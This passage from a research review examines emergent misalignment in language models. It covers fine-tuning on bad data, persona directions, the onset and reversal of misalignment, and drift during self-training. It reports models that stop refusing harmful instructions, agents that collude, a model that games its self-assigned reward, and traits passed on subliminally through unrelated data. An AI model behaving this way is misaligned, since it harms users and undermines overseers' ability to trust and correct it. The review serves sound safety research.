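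Drake and Eberstadt found much less agreement. Activations vary far more in some directions than in others, which can make unrelated directions look similar, so they corrected for this. After the correction, the directions for code and medical advice had a similarity of 0.27, and the other five pairs of datasets had similarities between 0.03 and 0.12. Repeated training on the same insecure code gave similarities between 0.75 and 0.84, so random variation between runs does not explain the low values.

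For financial and sports advice, the correction reduced the similarity from 0.57 to 0.04. Differences in model size and training method may also have contributed to the disagreement with Nadaf. Together, the results support a partly shared set of persona directions better than a single universal direction.

Only the inference account predicts that spreading a fixed amount of bad advice over more subjects will broaden the misalignment. Nadaf tested this by comparing one adapter trained on four subjects with a combination of four separately trained adapters. Joint training raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 nats more than the combination did. This gives the inference account only limited support. A harmless mixture of four subjects raised the log-probability by 115.2 nats, compared with 128.2 for the harmful mixture, and the comparison with the combined adapters changed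 sign when Nadaf used the full margin instead of the log-probability. The share of misaligned answers was 26.9 percent with four subjects and averaged 15.4 percent with one, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

Nadaf concludes that the experiments overall favour the inference account, alongside a large general effect of training. The removal and injection experiments are the best evidence for this, but they started from the instruction-tuned version of a single model, so they cannot show whether pretraining or post-training created the persona subspace.

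### Where persona directions come from

Drake and Eberstadt found that their persona direction already distinguished misaligned answers from aligned ones in the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, ranking the misaligned answer higher in about 89 percent of comparisons. The representation therefore existed before post-training, although modern pretraining data may include text written by other AI assistants.

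In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for possible sources of emergent misalignment, starting with sparse-autoencoder features in four open models. They compared models trained on harmful advice with models trained on good advice in the same field, then steered with about 30 candidate features per model. One in five of these features induced misalignment. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a feature for harmful jailbreak characters produced a misalignment rate of 62 percent, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest feature produced a rate of only 16 percent, less than fine-tuning did. How much a feature had risen during fine-tuning did not predict how strongly it steered behaviour, so a large rise is not evidence that a feature controls behaviour.

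Vetter and colleagues then searched one million web documents for those that activated the harmful features most. They found descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and coercion, and sarcastic opinion pieces. Many of these texts were not harmful in themselves. The models' pretraining data is not public, so these documents are only examples of the kinds of text that might have shaped the features.

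Training on such text alone did not reproduce the effect. The researchers turned human-written documents into answers by adding suitable questions, but the highest misalignment rate after training was 4.6 percent, in a model that was incoherent 32 percent of the time. They then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers based on the same documents. Training Gemma 3 27B on these produced a misalignment rate of 10.4 percent, with less than 10 percent incoherence. The misalignment rate was 4.0 percent when the source documents were random.

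One interpretation from Vetter and colleagues is that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role instead of creating a new one. The question-and-answer format may make this easier, or some other property of model-written text may matter. The second possibility would be important for self-updates, because a self-training model learns mostly from such text.

### The Assistant Axis and drift within conversations

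In the studies above, researchers looked for harmful characters. Lu and colleagues studied a wider range of 275 roles. They had models answer 240 questions in each role, under several prompts, and averaged the activations over the answers that expressed the role. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions of greatest variation, and only 4 to 19 directions were enough to explain 70 percent of the variance between roles.

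On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the most extreme roles, the default assistant was 0.03 from one end of the main direction and at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine. Lu and colleagues defined the *Assistant Axis* as the default assistant's average activations minus the average over all the roles.

Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to adopt another persona. When Qwen 3 32B was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally named the laboratory that developed it, but with steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced a mystical or theatrical style. Steering towards the assistant reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks, and limiting movement along the axis (*activation capping*) can also reduce them. But distance from the assistant doesn't determine which character replaces it. An angel and a demon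 were about equally far away, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

Lu and colleagues also followed simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the assistant persona when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it during conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI. The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far it moved from its previous position. The model's position seemed to depend mainly on what the user had just said. The results give little sign that a persona persists after the conversation changes, although each user message also reflects what came before it. The weights never changed, so these results cannot show whether a persona would persist through training.

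### Forced states and resting states

The graded results show that models can occupy states between ordinary and highly misaligned behaviour, but not that training would stop there. In the two-basin model, steering sets the position x directly, so the experiments measure behaviour at the chosen x, not where training would move x from there. Steering could hold a model in an intermediate state even if that state were unstable under training, just as a person could hold a ball on top of a ridge.

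A model with an intermediate misalignment rate does not necessarily have an intermediate character. The 45.4 percent rate at Nadaf's highest dose could come from a mixture of two characters or from answers that are all close to the threshold for misalignment.

A shared persona direction also does not establish that there are separate basins. The direction could lead from one basin to another, or it could lie within a single wide basin and mark where a persona becomes stronger.

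Nadaf's measurements of the loss around the assistant have the same limitation. Nadaf fitted the increase in loss at a distance t along the persona directions to |t|ᵏ. An exponent k above 2 would indicate a flat direction, along which the persona could move with unusually little increase in loss. The measured exponent was 2.001, almost the same as for random directions. The fit gave 4.00 for an artificial test case with an exponent of 4. The model was therefore at a regular minimum with no flat direction.

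Like the curvature, this exponent describes only the area near the starting point. To find a second basin, researchers would have to follow the loss much further or see where a displaced model settles.

Drake and Eberstadt came closer to a release test when they steered the 32-billion-parameter model towards its persona while fully fine-tuning it on insecure code. After they stopped steering, the misalignment rate was 0.50 percent, the same as without steering. If steering had moved the weights into a harmful basin, the model should have stayed misaligned. But the result does not rule out such a basin, because steering may have supplied the persona during training and left the weights without any training pressure to encode it.

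They also kept larger and larger fractions of the weight change from training on bad medical advice, and the misalignment rate rose steadily with the fraction kept. Intermediate weights can therefore produce intermediate rates of misalignment. A more direct test would continue training from those weights on neutral data. If a ridge separates the two characters, models on one side should return to the assistant character, while those on the other should become more harmful.

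## Measurements during training: how abrupt is the change?

Researchers study how training moves a model between ordinary and harmful behaviour either by training separate models on different amounts of bad data and comparing the results, or by testing successive checkpoints from a single run.

### How much bad data it takes

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad examples. One series mixed insecure code with secure code, and the other subtly wrong health advice with correct advice. The table shows each resulting model's misalignment score, in percent.

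| Share of bad examples | 0% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 17.7 |
| Wrong health advice | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 18.2 | 30.5 | 49.0 | 61.5 |

Misalignment in the health series seems to rise smoothly. It appears at about 25 percent bad advice, and from there the log-odds of a misaligned answer grow by roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for every ten percentage points. Several models have intermediate scores. In a two-basin landscape, models should instead stay near the assistant below a critical share of bad advice and end up far from it above that share. Judging by the scores alone, though, each intermediate model could still be a mixture of two characters.

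The code series looks more like a threshold. The log-odds rise by about 0.8 between 75 and 90 percent insecure code, and by about 2.6 between 90 and 100 percent. However, the final step also removes the last 600 secure examples, and even a few good examples may be enough to hold back broad misalignment.

The network's activations changed well before the score did. In both series, the toxic persona latent was substantially more active at 5 percent bad data, or 300 examples. On a wider set of tests, models also began to write more vulnerable code before they became broadly misaligned. The apparent threshold at 75 percent insecure code therefore comes partly from the score itself.

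The abruptness of the change also depends on the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. Without a cue in the prompt, GPT-4o's misalignment rate stayed below 0.4 percent in every mixture up to 90 percent insecure code. When the system prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3 percent with only 20 percent insecure code, and 25.0 percent with 90 percent. The average over all questions rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but misalignment appeared abruptly on some questions and peaked at an intermediate share on others. The differences between peak and trough persisted across six training runs per mixture, so a smooth average can hide abrupt changes on single questions.

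### Reversing the change

Wang and colleagues also took the model trained entirely on insecure code and fine-tuned it on good data, with four examples per step. Its misalignment score fell quickly.

| Step | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | 17.7% | 15.0% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Correct health advice | 17.7% | 12.9% | 5.7% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

They describe the secure-code result as 35 steps on 120 examples, but 35 steps of four examples each would be 140. The score had already reached 0.1 percent at step 30, after 120 examples. Health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked nearly as well.

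This result counts against a deep second basin. In the two-basin landscape, once a model has crossed the ridge, its answers should improve little until training pushes it back to the ridge. Here the score fell by more than three quarters in ten steps, and the slow first five steps are the only sign of resistance. The result also does not fit the simplest evidence model, because 120 good examples should not cancel 6,000 bad ones of equal strength. Perhaps most of the 6,000 examples added little evidence, or training gives more weight to recent examples.

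Comparing 120 examples with 6,000 makes the reversal look easier than it was, because the original training took only about 94 steps at the team's usual batch size of 64. The model also started at 17.7 percent, so it may never have settled in a second basin. The experiment does not show whether the health model, at 61.5 percent, would recover as fast.

The recovery was also incomplete. On the wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. Retraining on health advice lowered the toxic persona latent, but not to its starting point. It also left the model more likely to write insecure code than retraining on secure code did. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from another subject mainly suppresses the spread of misalignment and does less to undo the original training. Dubiński and colleagues found that a little misalignment remained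 even after training on 10,000 examples of helpful chat. With the Python-string prompt, GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 0.41 percent of the time, about ten times the rate without it.

### Alternating good and bad advice

Rao and colleagues tested whether a model can switch back and forth between good and bad behavior. They had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each question in a set of risky financial advice, producing 6,000 pairs of risky and safe answers. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in three phases, alternating between the risky (bad) and safe (good) answers in either bad-good-bad or good-bad-good order, and saved a checkpoint every five steps. If the model's history matters, as it does in a system with hysteresis, the second bad phase should have a different effect from the first.

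Misalignment at first seemed to follow the training data. It rose sharply in the first phase of bad advice and dropped within five training steps (40 examples) of good advice. With a rank-1 adapter, it then stayed low through the second phase of bad advice, as if a little good advice had made the model resistant to more bad advice.

The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the near-instant re-alignment largely disappeared, and a second round of bad advice made the model misaligned again. They saw similar trends with medical advice. Longer answers provide more tokens to learn from and may also teach a style that carries over to the test questions, but the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

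The same problem could affect the OpenAI reversal, although secure code and health advice had similar effects despite their very different formats. For now, neither the immunity nor the speed of re-alignment in the first version of this experiment is good evidence about basins.

Rao and colleagues also looked for an internal transition. By their account, Turner and colleagues had earlier reported a sharp change between aligned and misaligned regimes, visible as a sudden rotation in the weights of a rank-1 adapter. To look for it, they computed the cosine

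cos(vₜ₊₅ − vₜ, vₜ₋₅ − vₜ)

where vₜ is the adapter's weight vector at step t. The value is −1 if the weights move in a straight line and +1 if they turn back on themselves. Apart from the sharp turn near step 200, they found irregular peaks and troughs that grew larger in later phases, whether the model was getting better or worse.

The study covers one base model and measures behaviour using a judge with a cut-off, so it does not show that behaviour changed gradually.

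### When traits appear

Two other checkpoint studies disagree about when misalignment begins. In the workshop study *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical or mathematical answers that were normal, mildly bad or strongly bad. They tested the model every two steps and had a judge score its answers from 0 to 100 for hallucination (making up facts) and for "evil" (seeking to harm or manipulate).

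In the medical runs, the evil score began to rise at steps 14 to 16, within the first 4 percent of training. By step 20 it had reached 31 with mildly bad data and 47 with strongly bad data. The score is an average without a cut-off, so thresholding did not create this fast change. In the mathematics runs, the hallucination score rose above 60, but the evil score stayed below 1.

In the medical runs, the hallucination score rose from step 2 and peaked near 95, while the evil score rose later and peaked much lower. A clean persona switch should change both at about the same time. But making up medical facts is close to what the models were trained to do, so the order may only show that a model learns the narrow task before its behaviour changes elsewhere.

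Park and colleagues report a lead of 18 to 22 checkpoints, or 36 to 44 steps, which is hard to reconcile with an evil score that starts to rise by step 16. Coherence on the evil-trait questions also fell by 25 percent in the medical domain, so some of the change may be damage to the model. The study had one run for each of its six conditions.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found a much later onset. They trained copies of GPT-4o and twelve open models on secure or insecure code. They measured misalignment by comparing the two copies' average scores on 240 unfinished sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest open model, the gap between the copies stayed near zero until step 8 of about 40 and then grew sharply. By step 8, the model had learned 93 percent of the insecure-coding task.

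This is some of the best evidence for an abrupt change, because it comes from an average score and a comparison with harmless training. Across the seven affected runs, the last safe checkpoint, defined as the last one without a statistically significant gap, ranged from step 8 to step 36. Significance is also a cut-off, though, so a larger test could have detected the same gradual change earlier.

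Of the twelve open models, only two became misaligned with both random seeds, and three with just one. The seeds could differ because escape from a basin is random, or because the effect is weak and near the limit of detection. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, had a nonsignificant gap of 0.99 points with one seed and a significant gap of 2.06 with the other. Two seeds are too few to distinguish these explanations.

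Findings of early and late onset do not necessarily conflict. In Nadaf's insecure-code runs, the model's preferences changed early in training, but few of its sampled answers were misaligned even at the end.

#### Misalignment and training loss

Steps may also be a poor unit for comparing runs, since a higher learning rate changes the model more per step. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) instead compares misalignment with training loss, a measure of how badly the model fits its data. In most of the paper's experiments, misalignment rose roughly with the logarithm of the fall in loss. This curve has no obvious jump, but if loss fell suddenly during training, misalignment would still rise suddenly.

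Zhang and colleagues also searched for a different solution, in which a model learns risky financial advice but stays aligned elsewhere. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with learning rates that fell smoothly, restarted or moved up and down in cycles, since a sudden increase might move the weights into another basin. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both lower loss and better alignment than the other. The differences shrank as they tested more answers, so most were probably noise. They caution that the runs may have reached different minima that all cause misalignment. The search also does not test for a ridge between the original assistant and the misaligned model.

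### Value change in ordinary post-training

Emergent misalignment is an extreme case, because its training data are uniformly bad. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) tracked values through ordinary post-training. The study started from four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models and asked each checkpoint 550 questions on eleven contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. The model's value on a topic is the average of these probabilities over its answers.

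They used two measures of change. *Drift magnitude* is the difference in a stance's average probability between the start and end of a training phase. *Drift time* is the fraction of the phase that passes before the probability nears its highest or lowest point.

Most of the change came early in supervised fine-tuning, the stage that trains a model on example answers. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised its probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 38 percentage points, with a drift time of 0.09. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, raised its probability of a supportive stance by 15 points and barely raised its probability of a neutral one. The WildChat models became more neutral on other topics too, probably because GPT-3.5, which wrote the answers, tended to avoid taking sides.

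Preference training usually changed the model's stances less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. The effect still depended on the algorithm, since support on climate change rose by 1 point with DPO and by 27 points with SimPO. When the researchers used synthetic data with a clear contrast in values, preference training could reshape the model's stances.

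A fast start followed by a plateau fits a model that moves towards its training data and slows as it gets closer. The version of the evidence model with a continuous range of authors produces the same pattern. A switch out of a basin should begin with a long period of little change. But these runs started from base models, so they show how an assistant acquires values, which may differ from how it loses them. The researchers also saved checkpoints only every 100 or 500 steps, which could hide a short jump.

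### How a cut-off creates a jump

Rounding by the judge can make the problem with thresholds worse. Nadaf looked at 2,100 answers from a misaligned model and found that the judge had used only ten different alignment scores, all multiples of five. More than four fifths of the answers scored either 20 or 30. With the usual cut-off of 30, the misalignment rate therefore mostly measured how often the judge gave a score of 20 rather than 30.

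Suppose a model gets worse by the same amount at every checkpoint, and a judge rounds each answer's score to the nearest ten. Before rounding, the scores have a standard deviation of 3.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average assessment | 34 | 31 | 28 | 25 | 22 | 19 | 16 |
| Answers counted as misaligned | 0.1% | 2% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 98% | 99.9% |

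The average falls by 12 points out of 100 between checkpoints 2 and 6, while the misalignment rate rises from 2 to 98 percent. A researcher who tested only those two checkpoints would report a switch.

The coherence cut-off can also make a model appear to recover when it hasn't. When Nadaf injected the persona direction at a higher strength than those that produced 45.4 percent misalignment, the measured rate fell to 5.4 percent. It fell because only 4.7 percent of the model's answers were still coherent enough to count. Of those, 87 percent were misaligned.

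Researchers can reduce rounding by averaging the judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using its final choice. If the judge gives 55 percent to a score of 30 and 45 percent to 20, the weighted score is 25.5. If the probabilities later swap, the weighted score falls by only one point, to 24.5, while the judge's most likely score drops from 30 to 20. Park's team used weighted scores. The method requires a judge that writes each score as a single token. Nadaf's judge wrote one digit at a time, so the method would have recorded a score of 85 as 8. Weighting helps less if researchers then apply a cut-off to the scores.

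### Log-probability margins

A log-probability margin, like the one Nadaf measured for the first training step, compares the log-probabilities of a misaligned and an aligned answer chosen in advance, so it doesn't depend on a judge's scale or a cut-off. It can also detect changes in answers too rare to appear in a sample. If the probability of a harmful answer rises from one in a billion to one in a million, 400 sampled answers will almost certainly contain none at either checkpoint, but its log-probability rises by 6.9 nats.

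Because longer answers contain more tokens, they can produce larger changes. If each token's log-probability rises by 0.2 nats, a 50-token answer gains 10 nats and a 100-token answer gains 20. Nadaf therefore used pairs of similar length. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) divides by the number of tokens instead:

q(y|x) = (1/|y|) · Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the question, y the answer and |y| its length in tokens. The same paper reports judged answers separately, because a preference between two fixed answers does not show how often a model will misbehave.

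The margin can rise substantially even when training produces little misalignment. In Nadaf's comparison of four-subject mixtures, the harmless data raised it by 38.0 nats, almost as much as the 44.4 nats from the bad data, yet only 1.0 percent of sampled answers were misaligned after the harmless training. Both kinds of training made all the aligned and misaligned answers more likely. A rise in the margin is therefore meaningful only when compared with the rise from harmless training.

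A margin that changes smoothly during training is better evidence of gradual drift than a misalignment rate that does. If training moved a model quickly from one basin to another, the margin should jump as well, and the margins of separately trained copies should form two groups near the transition.

### Controls for a test of switching

A convincing test would combine the following controls. Several come from *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for emergent misalignment. None of the studies above has all of these controls.

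1. Many random seeds for each dataset, so that researchers can compare when each copy changes and whether the copies form separate groups.
2. Checkpoints close enough together for several to fall within the change.
3. A harmless control with the same questions, training settings and answer lengths. Domingues and colleagues trained such controls on the same prompts for twelve of their thirteen datasets, and these models showed almost no misalignment.
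4. A margin or average score alongside the misalignment rate, with results for several cut-offs and more than one judge.
5. The full distribution of scores at each checkpoint, to distinguish a mixture of two characters from one character that is changing.
6. Separate scores for several traits, on subjects outside the training data. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misbehaviour with 3,202 test items and found that models with almost the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways. The exclusion of training subjects also matters. In one of Nadaf's experiments, about a third of the answers that met the usual criteria for misalignment concerned the subject of the training data.
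7. Tests of knowledge, coherence and refusals, to separate a change of character from damage or greater compliance.
8. Test prompts with and without cues from the training data, since a persona may appear only in some contexts.
9. Further training from checkpoints before, during and after the change, first on neutral data and then on good data. If there are two basins, neutral training should send the copies to one side or the other, and those that have crossed should need a sustained push to return.

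## Repeated self-training of model weights

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the training data or the reward. A self-training model produces its own data, rewards or both, and each update usually starts from the previous update's weights. Its values can therefore change over many rounds without anyone intending it.

### Safety scores under self-training

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call self-improvement that leads to unintended harm *misevolution*. They tested models from three self-training methods. In Absolute-Zero, one model alternately invents and solves coding tasks. In AgentGen, a model generates simulated environments and writes planning tasks to train on. SEAgent, which operates a computer, finds the steps where it recently failed and focuses its training on them, so its tasks get harder as it improves.

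The researchers gave the models harmful requests from several safety benchmarks before and after self-training. All the Absolute-Zero and AgentGen models became less safe. SEAgent got worse in most of the risk categories of a computer-use benchmark. After self-training, it carried out harmful instructions, which it had previously refused, and no longer avoided phishing websites.

Safety declined even when the self-generated data contained nothing openly harmful. The accumulation account could explain this if some weight changes that help with coding also weaken refusals. The decline was also hard to reverse. After a short round of safety training, one 7-billion-parameter Absolute-Zero model's share of safe answers rose from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below the original model's level.

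Shao and colleagues ran Absolute-Zero for 200 steps on two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and measured safety every ten steps on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Safety declined in both models. They conclude that each step of self-training erodes safety a little, and they contrast this with a sudden collapse in an agent that changed only its memory.

The curves are weaker evidence of gradual change than they look, because the researchers smoothed them. Their method, LOWESS, fits a line to the measurements around each point and gives the nearest ones the most weight. Suppose 80 percent of answers are safe up to step 100 and 60 percent are safe from step 110 onwards. With 21 measurements, a basic LOWESS curve that uses the nearest two thirds of them at each point would spread most of this drop over 70 steps, falling from about 78 percent at step 70 to 62 percent at step 140.

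Averaging over prompts can also hide jumps. The models always output the most probable next token, so each prompt had one answer per checkpoint, which the judge marked as safe or unsafe. The label for a single prompt can therefore only change abruptly. If the labels for 80 prompts change from safe to unsafe at a steady four per ten-step interval, the average falls in a straight line. If 70 of them change in the same interval, the average drops suddenly, as it would in a persona switch. Counting the changed labels in each interval would distinguish these cases without smoothing.

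HarmBench is also a narrow measure of values. A model that complies with a harmful request may have become malicious, or it may be the same helpful assistant with weaker refusals. One of the two models in the 200-step experiment was a base model, which had no settled assistant persona to lose.

### A tipping point without a measurement

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about self-evolving agents. It describes a "phase transition" in which an agent stops following its training and starts doing whatever its environment rewards. The weights stay fixed during the experiments, although the title suggests a sudden change in the model itself. Only the prompt's record of past decisions and their rewards grows.

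In the first experiment, agents solved mathematics problems and could use a coding tool, which cost more than reasoning alone. Some had earlier been trained in ways that encouraged tool use, either on preferences between answers (DPO) or by reinforcement learning (GRPO). The agents saw zero to five easy problems, which usually didn't require the tool, and then hard ones. The table gives the percentage of hard problems on which they used the tool.

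| Easy problems seen | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B with DPO | Qwen3-4B with GRPO | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.2 | 59.2 | 57.3 | 58.6 |
| 1 | 52.9 | 58.6 | 41.4 | 47.8 |
| 2 | 38.2 | 45.2 | 32.5 | 45.2 |
| 3 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 26.8 | 45.9 |
| 4 | 27.4 | 37.6 | 22.3 | 49.7 |
| 5 | 24.8 | 28.7 | 17.2 | 47.1 |

Han and colleagues report that the Qwen models' tool use fell most between the second and third easy problems, but their table shows the largest drops earlier. The GRPO model's log-odds of using the tool fell by 0.64 after the first easy problem and by 0.24 to 0.38 after each later one. At a tipping point, the change should start slowly and then accelerate. The drops in the table are closer to the formula for examples in a prompt, in which each additional example adds less evidence than the one before.

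The second experiment has a threshold, but the researchers built it into the rules. Eight agents decide whether to collude. In one version, if at least four do, each colluder's capital grows by 20 percent. If fewer do, each colluder loses 20 percent. Agents that stay out keep what they have. An agent can therefore expect to gain from colluding only if it thinks there is a better than 50 percent chance that at least three of the other seven will join. If each of the others colludes independently with the same probability, colluding breaks even when that probability is about 36 percent.

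Training had reduced the initial collusion rate from 76.8 percent to 57.1 percent with DPO and 35.7 percent with GRPO. Over three rounds the rates rose again, but when success required six or eight colluders, they fell, often almost to zero. A group of agents that respond sensibly to these payoffs would shift toward or away from collusion even if no agent's values changed. The game's design therefore sets the tipping point, and Han and colleagues do not measure one inside a model.

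### Sixty runs with self-chosen rewards

Zhong's *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (2026) updates a model's weights using rewards the model assigns itself. Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, for 600 steps on 2,400 prompts. Most prompts were about the model, including its welfare, its persona and the risks of AI, and others were moral dilemmas. After each answer, the model gave itself a reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria for choosing the number.

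Zhong used two versions of the request for a reward, with 30 random seeds each. One asked the model only to rate its answer. The other told the model that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. The rating reply earned a reward only for containing a valid number, so training did not directly encourage higher ratings.

All 60 runs started from the same weights and used the same prompts in the same order, but they produced different personas. Some models described human-like feelings, and others expressed bliss or love for the universe. One became a Party loyalist. Another learned to call its answer a complete draft deserving "a full Band 10/10", in effect requesting a high reward from itself. The original model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, while the trained models' identities ranged from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China.

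The original model also denied having feelings, being conscious or suffering every time Zhong asked. After training, many checkpoints claimed feelings or consciousness, and a few claimed to be suffering. But many models had learned to answer "yes" to almost any question, so Zhong also reported results without the models that did this excessively.

#### Why the runs separate

The training algorithm, GRPO, helps explain how small accidents could grow. For each prompt, the model writes 16 answers, and the algorithm compares their rewards. In the standard version, the advantage of answer i is

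Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/s

where rᵢ is its reward, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the model gives 15 answers a 9 and one answer an 8. The lower-rated answer has an advantage of −3.87 and each of the others +0.26. The advantages would be exactly the same if the model had given the odd answer a 0. A one-point difference, which may be random, can therefore have as much effect as a nine-point one.

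Ratings from the untrained model gave little guidance. When Zhong asked it to grade its own answers, it gave a single number in only 71 of 248 replies, and 42 of those numbers were 9. Training would make an answer more likely if it happened to get a slightly better rating, and because the same weights produce both the answers and the ratings, the model's standards could shift along with its answers. The theory of self-grading predicts that an early advantage will be amplified in this way and determine the outcome.

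The variety among the 60 runs is hard to fit into a landscape with only two basins, which should produce two groups. If each run ended in one of K equally likely personas at random, K would have to be about 2,500 for there to be an even chance that all 60 differed. The true number of types may be much smaller, since runs that differ in other ways can share traits such as claiming feelings. The personas may also form a continuum, so that a model could move gradually from one to the next.

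#### Do the checkpoints show jumps?

Zhong tested each run every 50 steps on 62 prompts outside the training set and found that each checkpoint's answers were largely consistent across questions. The new personas are therefore fairly coherent, but a change only counts as a persona switch if it is also fast.

The checkpoints are too far apart to show how fast the changes were. Each step used four prompts with 16 answers each, and checkpoints were 3,200 rated answers apart, or 50 steps. A change that took 40 steps could fall entirely between two checkpoints and look the same as one that took a single step. Different identities at two neighbouring checkpoints would be weak evidence of a jump, but a series of checkpoints with intermediate states would be good evidence against one. Zhong published the transcripts, so other researchers can look for intermediate states and rerun the training with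 closer checkpoints where identities change.

Zhong calls the work mostly a "toy project", used a very small model, and did not test how most of the design choices affected the result. Most of the training prompts were about the model itself, so its new identity is partly the narrow behaviour it practised. This makes the experiment weaker evidence on whether such a change would spread to medical or financial advice. Some of the outcomes, such as strings of hyphenated words, look more like damage than a new persona.

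### Language that converges, personas that diverge

Guo and colleagues found much more uniform results when they trained two 7-billion-parameter language models on their own text for ten generations, with five random seeds per condition. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the next generation was trained on them. One of their measures was *compositionality*, here the rank correlation between how much two sentences differ in meaning and how much they differ in grammatical structure. It is high if sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar structures.

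Without a filter, compositionality rose to 0.47 by generation 3 and then fell to 0.31 by generation 10. A second set of runs began with artificial text that was as regular as possible. Compositionality started at 0.52, reached 0.54 at generation 3 and ended at 0.33. With both starting texts, compositionality rose and then fell to a similar final value. This fits the theory of iterated learning, in which the first learner's data has no lasting effect, although ten generations are not enough to show that either set of runs had settled.

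Results varied between seeds. If the published effect size for the first set of runs compares generation 3 with generation 10, it implies a standard deviation of about 0.08 between seeds, half the size of the decline. The direction of change was more consistent across runs than the final value. The early rise could also mislead anyone monitoring self-training, because a forecast based on the first three generations would have predicted further improvement.

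A filter mattered only when it selected for something relevant. Guo and colleagues had a larger model score each passage for its consistency and for how well a reader could answer questions about it or summarise it. Keeping the highest-scoring 70 percent sustained compositionality, while keeping a random 70 percent did not. This matches the theory, since a random filter adds no selection pressure.

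There are several possible reasons why language converged in these experiments while personas diverged in Zhong's:

- **Starting weights.** Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the original base model in every generation, so only the data carried changes forward. In Zhong's runs, each update built on the last, and accidental changes could accumulate in the weights.
- **Feedback.** The language models either had no filter or had one that stayed the same. Zhong's model supplied its own rewards, and its standards could change during training.
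- **Sampling noise.** If 10 percent of a model's answers have some trait, the share in a random sample of 50,000 has a standard error of 0.13 percentage points. In a sample of 64, the number of answers in one of Zhong's training steps, it is 3.75 points.
- **The measure.** Compositionality describes grammar and meaning across a large body of text. A Party loyalist and a lover of the universe could write equally regular sentences, so 60 different personas might all have the same score.

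The last difference means the two results do not contradict each other. A model's language could settle into a predictable pattern while its persona depended on chance. Testing this would require measuring both in the same runs, with some runs restarting from the original weights and others continuing from the latest weights.

Only two sets of experiments here, the 200-step runs by Shao and colleagues and the 60 runs by Zhong, tested a model repeatedly as changes from its own training accumulated. Shao and colleagues measured responses to harmful requests, and Zhong's checkpoints were widely spaced, so neither set can show whether values across many subjects changed together within a few updates.

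Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Applied to self-reward, the framework might show whether a persona spread because the model's ratings consistently favoured it or by chance.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A self-training model can also pass on traits that no reader would notice in its data. In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a "teacher" model with some trait writes text about something else, and a "student" model picks up the trait by training on it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced the effect in these steps:

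1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues thousands of sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes any continuation that contains something other than numbers and separators.
4. The student trains on 10,000 of the remaining sequences, without seeing the prompt about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

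A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Let θ₀ be the weights of the student, and suppose that the teacher's weights are θ₀ + a, where a is a small change that includes its love of cats. For prompts about numbers, the two models' outputs differ by approximately Ja, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one small gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

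Δ = ηJᵀJa

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

a · Δ = η|Ja|² ≥ 0

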